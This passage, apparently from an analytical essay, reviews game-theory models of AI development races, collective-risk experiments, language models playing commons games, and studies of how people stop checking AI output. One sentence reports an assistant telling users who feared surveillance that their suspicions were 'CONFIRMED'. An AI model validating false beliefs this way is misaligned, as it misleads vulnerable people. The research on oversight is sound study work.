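Even a small delay could still lose a firm the whole market if the first to finish takes all of it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race for a commercial prize that an early lab is more likely to win. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a year multiplies them by 2.5. A lab that arrives a year after two evenly matched rivals then has about a 17% chance of the prize, compared with a third if all three arrive together. If a head start counted twice as much, the late lab's chance would be about 8%. Gan chose how much a head start counts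 so that the labs in the model would race at an assumed speed, and did not measure it.

### Two firms and two games

Firm A and Firm B each decide whether to race or hold back. In each cell of the table below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If A refuses to race, B still does best by racing, so A gets 0 instead of 1 and the technology arrives anyway.

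According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), this is how people who favour racing see the competition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The paper disputes that view. It also notes that only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact values.

Now suppose that whenever one or both firms race, there is a 50% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Their expected payoffs in those cases fall by half.

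| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

A now does better by holding back if B holds back, but still does better by racing if B races. Economists call this an assurance game, because each firm will hold back if it can be sure the other will too. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence is this kind of game, which it calls a trust dilemma.

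Suppose both firms are racing in the assurance game and A publicly stops. A's payoff at first falls from 0.5 to 0. But B now gets 2 if it keeps racing and 3 if it stops, so it has a reason to stop, and if it does, A also gets 3. In the prisoner's dilemma, B would get 4 by racing and 3 by stopping, so it would keep racing.

Strictly speaking, A isn't pivotal even in the assurance game, because the chance of disaster would still be 50% if B kept racing. A's refusal works because it changes what B wants to do. The four questions about a supposed choice therefore omit an important one, whether anyone would follow.

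The size of the risk determines which game the firms are playing. Racing against a firm that holds back has a payoff of 4 if no disaster happens, so holding back becomes the better reply to that firm once the chance of disaster is above 25%. Even then, A's best choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to hold back. At a 50% risk of disaster, A should hold back if it thinks the chance that B will is above about 33%. At a 30% risk, that chance must be above about 78%.

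These thresholds depend heavily on the payoffs. In the repeated race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always play safe get 59 each. A player who always plays unsafe against a safe rival gets 121.6 on average, but loses it all if a disaster occurs. If players can choose only between these two strategies, safe play is the best reply to a safe rival when the chance of disaster is above about 51.5%, and also to an unsafe rival when it is above about 92%. Between those figures, the players are in an assurance game, where each does best by matching the other's choice.

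### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race that many later papers cite. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c − s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

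A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If *µ* is large, teams differ a lot in capability, so a team gains relatively little by skimping on safety.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's expected payoff by *εse/µ*, because it wins more often, and lowers it by *ε/n*, because its wins are riskier. These effects balance at *s* = *µ/(en)*, which is the equilibrium safety level. If that number is above 1, the equilibrium is complete safety.

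If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x/(en − e + 1)*, again capped at 1. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader wins with a safety level of *Δ/e*, where *Δ* is its lead over the second team. The table shows the chance of disaster under these formulas when *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1.

| What teams know about capability | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
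| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and *µ* is large. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With *µ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 5% with two teams and 4% with five.

Information about capability also raises the chance of disaster in this table, because a leader that knows its rival is close will cut safety to stay in front. When *µ* and *e* are both low, though, public information can be safer than private. Lower enmity always reduces the risk. In the table's two-team race with public information, reducing *e* from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of disaster from 42% to 23%.

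The version with public information also helps show whose refusal matters. If three teams have capabilities of 2.0, 1.7 and 1.2, and *e* = 1, the leader is 0.3 ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the weakest team withdraws, the chance stays at 70%. If the runner-up withdraws, the leader is 0.8 ahead and the chance falls to 20%. If the leader withdraws, the runner-up wins with a lead of 0.5 and the chance is 50%.

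The runner-up matters most here because the leader hurries to stay ahead of it. The leader's withdrawal could also make disaster more likely. If three teams had capabilities of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.4, the leader's withdrawal would leave two closely matched teams and raise the chance of disaster from 50% to 90%.

Later work supports the result about the number of competitors. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and find that having more firms shifts resources towards speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region", where firms invest and deploy as fast as possible despite expecting a loss. Racing can make sense for a single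 firm if a disaster caused by a rival would ruin it anyway.

### When a rival can see someone stop

In Armstrong's model, each team chooses once, so nobody can respond to a refusal. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that keep developing AI until they stop for good. In this model, further development causes the danger, so the danger ends once both firms have stopped, and they keep earning profits from what they have built.

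Each firm weighs the extra profit from further development against the risk of disaster. Suppose another month of development would raise a firm's profits by 4% while its rival stands still, but carries a 3% risk of disaster. The firm will continue even if its rival has stopped. If the risk is 5%, the firm will stop as soon as it sees its rival stop. The rival knows this, so it can safely stop first. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if firms see each other's decisions immediately, and each knows the other is rational, both will stop by the time the risk exceeds the gain.

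Their paper quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

If a firm would learn of its rival's stop only after a long delay, neither may dare to stop first, and both may race until disaster strikes. If each firm thinks the other is quite likely to be a reckless type that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms could stop at once or race to disaster. At that level of trust, learning of a stop sooner can even make an early stop less likely, because each firm would rather wait to see the other stop first.

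This is consistent with Armstrong's result that information is dangerous. The teams in his model learn how close their rivals are and can respond only by cutting safety, whereas these firms learn that a rival has stopped and can stop too.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady rate *g*, a fraction of the fastest speed at which firms can develop AI, and disaster is possible only when the most advanced AI is ahead of safety research. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate *β*.

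If both firms slow to the pace of safety research, each gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), because it loses the gain from its own extra progress but avoids the harm from its rival's. A firm that slows alone gives up (1 − *g*)*α*. If the risk from racing, expressed as a constant rate, is below the smaller amount, the firms can't sustain a permanent slowdown. If it is above the larger amount, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival didn't. Between the two amounts, the firms could end up either racing or keeping pace with safety research.

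In one example, *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = ½, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the risk is 0.9. A firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up. Whether this refusal to race works depends on the rival. If the rival then slows too, both stay safe permanently. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has to race as well, and earns about 1.5% less than if it had never slowed.

The threat of a renewed race can also keep both firms slow. Suppose the firms in the prisoner's dilemma above play it every year, and each holds back until the other races, then races forever. A firm that races first gets 4 that year and 1 every year after, instead of 3 every year. It gains only if it values next year's payoff less than a third as much as this year's. The threat works only if no single year decides the race for good.

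A firm can also cheat by building advanced models in secret. If rivals learn about a model only when the firm deploys it six months later, and *g* = ½, the firm gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed development before they can respond. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten this delay by letting outside evaluators such as METR track their internal models.

### Three labs, or two countries with inspectors

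In Gan's main example, three labs are developing AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When they race, they get there in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all had to follow the rule that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6%. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the total hazard by at least 8.3%, whereas under the joint rule a reduction of 0.25% is enough. Most of the difference comes from competition for the prize.

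Each lab contributes a third of the hazard, so if only one follows the slow rule and the others don't react, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 61% on Gan's formula. This is a large reduction for one company to make, but still far above 6%. According to Gan, the other labs would also slow down, but only partway.

Whether one lab's small slowdown spreads to the others depends on the number of labs and the value of the prize. Gan finds that when all labs start at the same speed, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each lab keeps without it, where *N* is the number of labs. With two labs this is always true. With three the prize has to be worth more than 3 times as much, and with four more than 8 times. If the prize is worth less than that, the others speed up.

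*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a prisoner's dilemma between two countries. Each gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances while the other pauses gets 3.2, and the other gets 0.6. If inspectors have a 32% chance of catching a secret advance in time, and the other country would then resume racing, cheating has an expected payoff of 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as complying. With a higher chance of detection, the game becomes an assurance game, in which each country does better by complying if it expects the other to comply, but both may still race if neither expects that.

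Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so cheating gets faster. A country that starts six months behind would need 12 months to catch up if it began cheating at the start of the pause, but less than six months if it began two years later. Inspectors therefore have to look harder over time. In Gan's example, the countries stop finding this worth the cost after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to about 32 months, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting.

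*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also predicts that verification would make an agreement more stable, because a cheater would find it harder to build a large lead. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, however, verification slows development but adds instability at the end of a race, when one side could break out.

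### Assumed payoffs

None of these models can show whether AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, because the modellers chose the payoffs. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an AI Futures Project scenario, and says there is no evidence on how much the two countries value survival and control.

An assumption about how the race ends can matter just as much. In the two-country model, if both sides pause for 24 months, the chance of catastrophe is 7% when the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other, and 79% when both countries have to finish.

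*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) points out that states' choices also depend on how bad they think losing control would be. The paper assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and finds that a pause becomes rational for both states if they consider that catastrophe bad enough compared with losing the race. Two governments with the same technology could therefore be in different games if the reports they have read lead them to judge the catastrophe differently.

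### Who could change the outcome

**A leading lab** can change the outcome most when its lead is large. Roussel and colleagues find that two nearly level states tend to race, while a leader with a larger advantage may pause even though the laggard races. The leader's pause can also slow the follower. In Gan's two-country model, the follower gets 81% of its initial progress by learning from the leader, so a country six months ahead can stop for about 12 months before the follower catches up. If the leader spends this time on safety research, the chance of catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%, compared with 27% if both countries pause for a year. This result assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from both, but a lab in a similar position might achieve a similar reduction.

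**A follower** that stops usually does little to reduce the danger directly, since the leader's AI creates most of it. But a close follower, unlike a distant one, can make the leader feel safe enough to slow down, either by withdrawing or by showing that it will slow down once it has caught up.

None of these models includes a chip supplier, but Gan tests restrictions on a follower's hardware. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens the time it needs to catch up from 12 months to 13.3. If the leader uses the extra time to pause for longer, the chance of catastrophe falls from 29% to 24%. A supplier's refusal therefore helps mainly by giving the leader more time, and only if the follower can't buy the chips elsewhere. Keeping research secret helps more in this model, since halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader reduces the chance of catastrophe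 to 18%.

A state can make all its own labs slow down, which no lab can do. In Gan's three-lab model, that would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%, but only without foreign competition. If a foreign rival is six months behind, the same slow pace lets it overtake after about 14 months. A badly designed rule could be worse than none. A ceiling on monthly risk lowers the chance that the country's own labs cause a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, but raises the worldwide chance from 80% to 97%. The worldwide chance rises because the ceiling slows those labs just when their AI is most powerful, and the rival catches up. A state in this position needs a rule that keeps its lead or an agreement with the rival.

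**An investor** doesn't appear in the models either. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, so an investor who withholds money could delay it if nobody else provides the money. The effect on safety is less clear, because extra resources raise the risk in some markets and lower it in others. An investor with equal shares in all three of Gan's labs would collect the same prize whichever lab won, and so would gain nothing from the contest and should want all three to slow down.

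## Experiments on groups with no visible threshold and no decisive member

In most models of competition, the players know the chance of disaster and respond to it sensibly. Real people may do neither, so economists and psychologists have had volunteers play similar games for money. Typically, everyone in a group loses money unless the members together give up enough to prevent a catastrophe. Experimenters can bring these games closer to the diffuse failure stories by hiding the point at which catastrophe begins and by writing the rules so that few people expect their own choice to matter.

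### A known threshold

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced a game that many later experiments adapt. Six players start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a shared fund. If the fund reaches €120, the players keep whatever they have left, and the fund pays for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it falls short, they have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of losing the rest of their money, depending on the condition.

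Most groups missed the target, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which re-ran the 90% version. At a risk of 10%, missing it was reasonable, because a player who gives a fair share of €20 keeps €20, while a player in a group that gives nothing has a 90% chance of keeping €40. At a risk of 90%, giving nothing leaves a player with €4 on average, yet only about half of the groups reached the target. These players knew how much they needed to collect and what they could lose, which is more than anyone knows in the diffuse stories.

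### An uncertain threshold

In 2012, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found that groups cooperated just as well when they didn't know how bad a catastrophe would be, but that cooperation collapsed when they didn't know where the threshold was. In a 2014 paper, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, they tested how much uncertainty about the threshold it takes for cooperation to collapse.

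Five hundred students at the University of Magdeburg played in groups of ten, with ten groups in each of five conditions. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, whoever bought it. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost €15. Members first proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, neither of which was binding, and then bought their chips in a single round.

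In one condition the threshold was 150 chips. In the other four, a computer picked the threshold at random from a range around 150 after the students had bought their chips, so a group could be sure of being safe only if it bought enough to meet the top of the range.

Suppose a group is about to buy exactly that many, and one member considers buying one fewer €1 chip. She would save €0.95, because she would give up the chip's €0.05 return. If the threshold is known to be 150, dropping the chip costs her €15 for certain. If the threshold could be anywhere from 145 to 155, dropping the chip raises the risk of that loss by 10 percentage points, an expected loss of €1.50, so she should still buy it. If the range is 140 to 160, her expected loss is only €0.75, and she does better by keeping the money. Her expected loss equals the €0.95 saving when the range is about 15.8 chips wide.

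| Threshold | Expected loss from dropping one chip | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.00 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 for certain, the rest with at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | None | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | None | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | None for certain, though one group cut its risk by 7% | 18% |

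Behaviour changed sharply where the theory predicted. When the range was wide, students gave more than the zero the theory predicted, but many bought only the cheap chips. The expensive chips were still worth buying for the group. With a range of 140 to 160, an expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 and reduces the ten members' combined expected loss by €7.50.

Cooperation depends on knowing where the threshold lies because each member can then see that their own contribution could decide the outcome. If a group needs 150 chips to prevent a catastrophe and is buying exactly 150, any member who buys one fewer will cause it. When the threshold could be anywhere in a wide range, any particular chip is unlikely to matter. A company that drops one more human check is in a similar position. That check might be the one people would have needed to regain control, but it probably isn't, and the company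 keeps the savings either way.

### A warning halfway through

In the stories, people start out ignorant and may learn more as the danger gets closer. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this with 240 people from an Australian university (average age 24). They played Milinski's ten-round game in 40 groups of six. Each player had $40 and would lose 90% of what remained if the group missed the threshold.

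Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it was a random amount between $0 and $240. In round six, some of these groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range, either to $84–$156 or to $108–$132.

| What the group knew | Average total contribution | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Exact threshold | $119 | 90% |
| Wide range throughout | $101 | 42% |
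| Wide range, then $84–$156 | $109 | 38% |
| Wide range, then $108–$132 | $124 | 61% |

The harm from uncertainty is well supported, since Hurlstone and colleagues calculate similar figures, 100% and about 42%, for an earlier experiment with the same first two conditions. The benefit of the precise warning is less certain. It clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, but with only ten groups per condition, the rise from 42% to 61% could be due to chance. The vaguer warning seems not to have helped. This is discouraging for anyone relying on warning shots, because an AI accident might show that a danger exists without showing how close it is.

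Uncertainty hurt these groups mainly by making safety too expensive, so the 42% probably doesn't reflect a failure to cooperate. The threshold could be as high as $240, all the money the group had, so even a perfectly united group would do best by contributing about $107 and accepting a 56% chance of catastrophe. The real groups contributed almost that much, whereas purely selfish players would have contributed about $11 between them. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, a united group would always have bought enough chips to be safe, so the students' failure there was a failure to cooperate.

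Most groups that received the precise warning made a different mistake by aiming for about $120, the middle of the range, which left a 50% chance of catastrophe. A group could have made itself completely safe by contributing $132, or $22 per member, but only two of the ten did. If regulators published a best estimate of the point at which AI becomes dangerous, companies might likewise aim for the estimate instead of staying well below it.

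Other measures can help groups cooperate. Hurlstone and colleagues describe two earlier experiments in which the players knew the threshold. In one, a compulsory target halfway through the game modestly improved the chance of reaching the final target. In the other, rich and poor players did much better when they could tell each other what they planned to give. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* also found that communication helped, even in culturally mixed groups, though it had no effect on determined free riders.

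### One refusal among eight

*Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) describes an experiment in which players knew exactly what would cause the harm and were uncertain only about one another's choices. The experimenters asked 124 people, mostly students, to decide alone whether to accept €10. If a participant accepted, the experimenters gassed a healthy young mouse, and if the participant refused, the mouse lived for about two years. Before choosing, participants watched a video showing how the mouse would be killed.

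Another 128 people made the same choice in groups of eight, all at the same time. Each member who accepted got €10, but if even one accepted, all eight of the group's mice died. (These were surplus laboratory mice that would all have died without the experiment, which participants learned only afterwards.)

Of the people who decided alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups. Every mouse in every group died. People who thought they were less likely to be pivotal were more likely to take the money. About 18% of those who were sure their choice made no difference refused it anyway.

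The rule that one acceptance was enough caused far more of the mice's deaths than the change in behaviour did. Even if people in groups had accepted no more often than people alone, the chance of all eight refusing would have been 0.54^8, or about 0.7%. Whoever sets such a rule therefore has much more influence over the outcome than any member of the group. This matters for where choice lies because legislators and boards write such rules before anyone has to make the individual decisions.

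The difference in the mouse experiment is only just statistically significant by the usual test, so it helps that the same team repeated the experiment with 481 other people and a different choice, between keeping €10 and giving €15 to a charity for children with cancer. Among people who decided alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% in groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled the whole group's donation. None of the 15 groups donated anything. When participants chose again, selfish choices rose by another 12.5 percentage points in the groups but by less than one point among people who decided alone.

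Falk and colleagues also had 30 groups choose one member at a time, with each member seeing the earlier choices. In the first round, about 32% of members took the money while the donation was intact, compared with about 95% once someone had destroyed it. Of the people who chose first, 43.3% took the money in the first round and 76.7% in the second. Most of those who refused in the first round had seen a later member destroy the donation.

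In Karnofsky's dialogue, A reasons in much the same way when B asks for a halt. Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer who helped hide Enron's losses, did too. Falk and colleagues quote him as saying that the company would have found another CFO if he had refused, though he added that this was no excuse.

The experiment fits Karnofsky's scenario, where one reckless developer might be enough to cause disaster, better than Critch's production web. In the production web, harm grows as more companies give up human control, so one company's refusal might still prevent a little of it.

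### AI races around a table

Neither set of experiments involves AI, but the tabletop game *Intelligence Rising* does. Its players act as governments and technology companies, such as the United States, China, Microsoft and Baidu, that compete to build radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games, totaling almost 200 hours, played between September 2020 and July 2024. An independent expert questioned the three lead facilitators about what they had seen.

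The facilitators reported that players found cooperation hard and usually achieved it only when a government imposed it, by nationalising companies or partnering with them. Even after teams agreed to slow down and focus on safety, they struggled to trust one another, and deception was common. Companies generally raced. They stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Governments tended to react slowly. Good outcomes almost always required coordination between teams that had strong reasons to compete.

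These games leave more room for decisive choices than the diffuse stories do. A player who runs a government can take control of its companies, and the other players can see who did it. But that choice doesn't determine what the other governments do. The races often split the players into national blocs, and the losing bloc then used military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI.

This is weaker evidence than the laboratory results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe their findings with words such as "usually" and "often" instead of giving a rate of coordination, and they rely on the impressions of three people who ran the games. The designers also wanted to teach players about catastrophic risks and built the game around a race, so the game can't show that a real race would start. Role-play has limits too: the facilitators noticed that even American players had trouble switching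 between playing a president of one party and a president of the other.

### Language models in the same dilemmas

AI systems make many of the decisions in the diffuse stories, so researchers have also put language models into these games. In GovSim, a simulation from 2024, groups of models share a resource such as a fishery and ruin it if they take too much. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reports that most groups failed to preserve it. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), they failed mostly because the models couldn't reason well about the long-term effects of taking more.

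In a newer version, five models propose laws for the fishery as computer code, vote on them and are then bound by them. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) found that when fish were plentiful, this self-government raised the rate at which the whole community survived by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when the fishery couldn't feed all five.

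In the newest experiment, *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (October 2026), Huynh, Pham and colleagues ran 3,950 games based on Milinski's. They used five models, each from a different developer, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, and varied the risk of catastrophe from zero to 100%. Four of the five models gave roughly a fair share at every risk above zero. Four of the five also gave money when there was no risk and giving could only cost them.

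The models hardly adjusted their contributions to the risk, so this result is less encouraging than it looks next to Milinski's human groups, half of which failed even at a risk of 90%. Several models could correctly identify which strategy would earn more at a given risk, yet they contributed about the same amount regardless. Only GPT-5.6 Luna gave little at low risk and a fair share at high risk. When five scripted partners made every contribution a waste, no model stopped contributing entirely.

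A habit of paying a fair share works when everyone knows the threshold, as they do in all of these games. If the threshold is unknown, nobody can calculate a fair share, so the habit might not help.

Huynh and colleagues also mixed different models in the same group. A group that was paying exactly enough often failed if one member stopped paying in the last round, but a group that was paying more than it needed could still succeed. Having no decisive member is therefore sometimes an advantage, because with a large enough safety margin, no single company's carelessness would cause a catastrophe.

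The team then calculated which models would spread if agents copied whichever ones earned more. When the whole population was a single group of six, the lowest-contributing model spread, because it always earned more than the others in the group. In larger populations whose members mixed at random, a model that contributed exactly its fair share did best at moderate and high risk, presumably because groups of models that contributed little so often lost everything.

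This bears on Critch's worry that competition favours companies that care only about growth. Careful companies could win if careless ones mostly ruined themselves and their neighbours. But a worldwide catastrophe would harm every company, so the one that contributes least to preventing it has the advantage.

Language models, however, are poor substitutes for human players. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* cites a comparison with twenty datasets on human behaviour, in which even the strongest models matched people only modestly. The games are better evidence of how AI agents might behave if companies let them negotiate or manage shared resources.

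### From students to companies and governments

The players in these experiments stood to lose at most a few dozen euros or dollars. In theory, larger stakes shouldn't matter much, because the dividing line in Barrett and Dannenberg's game depends on how large the loss is compared with the cost of a chip. Multiplying every amount by a billion would leave it at 15.8 chips. But many students gave more than was in their own interest, and a company might be less generous with a billion euros than a student is with one. The direction of these effects is more likely to carry over to larger stakes than the percentages are.

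The games were also short, while companies and governments deal with one another for years and can bargain, inspect and punish. The evidence on whether repetition helps is mixed. Hurlstone's groups coped better with an uncertain threshold over ten rounds than Barrett and Dannenberg's did in one, although the two games differed in other ways. Falk's groups became more selfish when they chose again. The effect may depend on what people learn from the earlier rounds. A company that slows down has more reason to do it again if its rivals followed than if it slowed down alone and lost customers.

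Unlike AI companies, the members of most of the laboratory groups were equals. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that actors with both the resources and an understanding of the risks are rare and can do far more than others to raise or lower the danger. The head of a leading AI company therefore has less excuse than a student in a group of eight for saying that a refusal would change nothing, while a manager who automates one department has more excuse than either.

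The laboratory is much easier than the real world in one respect, because the players took the experimenters' word that a threshold existed and that crossing it would cost them money. Karnofsky's B would have to convince A that there is a threshold before they could argue about where it is.

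## How human checks are given up in everyday AI use

In the diffuse stories, small decisions to hand work to AI add up to a loss of control. People already make such decisions, and AI companies' logs record many of them. The logs can show what people stopped doing or checking themselves, and often whether a user, a manager or a product team made that choice.

### Asking an assistant what to do

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations in which an AI assistant might displace someone's own judgement. They used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer site for Anthropic's assistant, Claude. Two of the paper's four authors were at Anthropic when they wrote it, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

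Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person has inaccurate beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or acts against their own values. For example, someone short of time who wants to protect a forest might ask an assistant to draft a public comment, then submit it even though it doesn't express their view. A transcript rarely shows a person's values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for disempowerment, from none to severe.

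Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations (about 1 in 1,300). In some of these, Claude told users who thought they were under surveillance that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". At a rate of 0.076%, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases of this kind daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

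In 0.018% of conversations, the user showed signs of having acted against their own values. Typically, they had sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it ("it wasn't me"). The true figure is probably higher, because people who regret a message don't always come back to tell Claude.

The users made most of these decisions. They asked for a script or a moral verdict and seldom argued with the answer. They couldn't take back a message they had sent, but they could write the next one on their own. Anthropic also has some influence, because how it trains Claude affects whether Claude gives a verdict or asks what matters to the user.

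User ratings would be a poor guide for that training. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had visibly adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average only where people had acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own, often with signs of regret. A company that relied on complaints would therefore hear about the messages users regretted but miss the false beliefs.

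In the same rating data, which cover more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, moderate and severe potential became more common, rising sharply around June 2025. The rise appears even within the riskiest topics, so a change in what people talk about can't fully explain it. A change in who leaves ratings might explain it, because as models fail at fewer simple tasks, fewer people complain about those failures, and personal conversations become a larger part of the sample.

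### Twice as many changes to review

At work, people may have a formal duty to check what AI produces. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer publicly set a target for engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged each month within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the product.

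He and colleagues followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests, according to the company's own labels, and output per active developer had reached 2.09 times its level in early 2025.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Reviewed by at least one human | 89% | 68% |
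| Reviewed with written comments from a human | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved about twice as many without comment.

By these figures, for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, 39 got written comments from a human and 11 got no human review. It now handles about 310, of which about 65 get written comments and 99 get no human review. People now carefully review more pull requests than before, but a much smaller share of the total.

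The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat, and reverts, which undo an earlier change, didn't become a larger share of the total. This is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But a merge shows little about quality once reviewers have become more lenient, and reverts don't reveal faults that build up slowly.

The chief technology officer chose the target, but the study doesn't mention anyone telling reviewers to look less closely. Reviewers began doing so one pull request at a time, without meeting to decide it as the boards in Critch's production web do when they waive their check-ins. The target counted merged pull requests, not reviews, so managers could see the number improve without seeing what had happened to the checks. Late in the period, the company explicitly chose to start letting some pull requests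 through with AI review and automatic approval.

The company hadn't restored the old level of human review by April 2026. It could have required written comments again, but returning to 39% at the new volume would have taken about 86% more commented reviews. The same rule would have taken far less extra work in June 2025. He and his colleagues recommend that companies set targets for review as well as output, and decide in advance which changes may skip human review.

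This was one company, keen on AI and with no limit on its tool budget, so other firms may change more slowly.

### From approving each step to watching

Claude Code is an AI agent from Anthropic that edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. Until recently, it asked for permission before each action unless the user had changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

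The more experienced users also interrupted the AI more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work done between one user message and the next.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the AI, but do so by watching and stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving each step.

That is plausible, though the two groups may differ in more than experience. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the study's publication in February averaged about five a day. These heavy users may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more interruptions regardless of experience.

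Other figures from the study suggest that people watch complex work less closely. When businesses connected their own software to Claude, a human appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside the company, collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. The sessions were mostly from Claude Code, with some from rival agents. The share of sessions in which virtually all the code kept by developers came from the agent rose from under 20% to over 50% in eight months.

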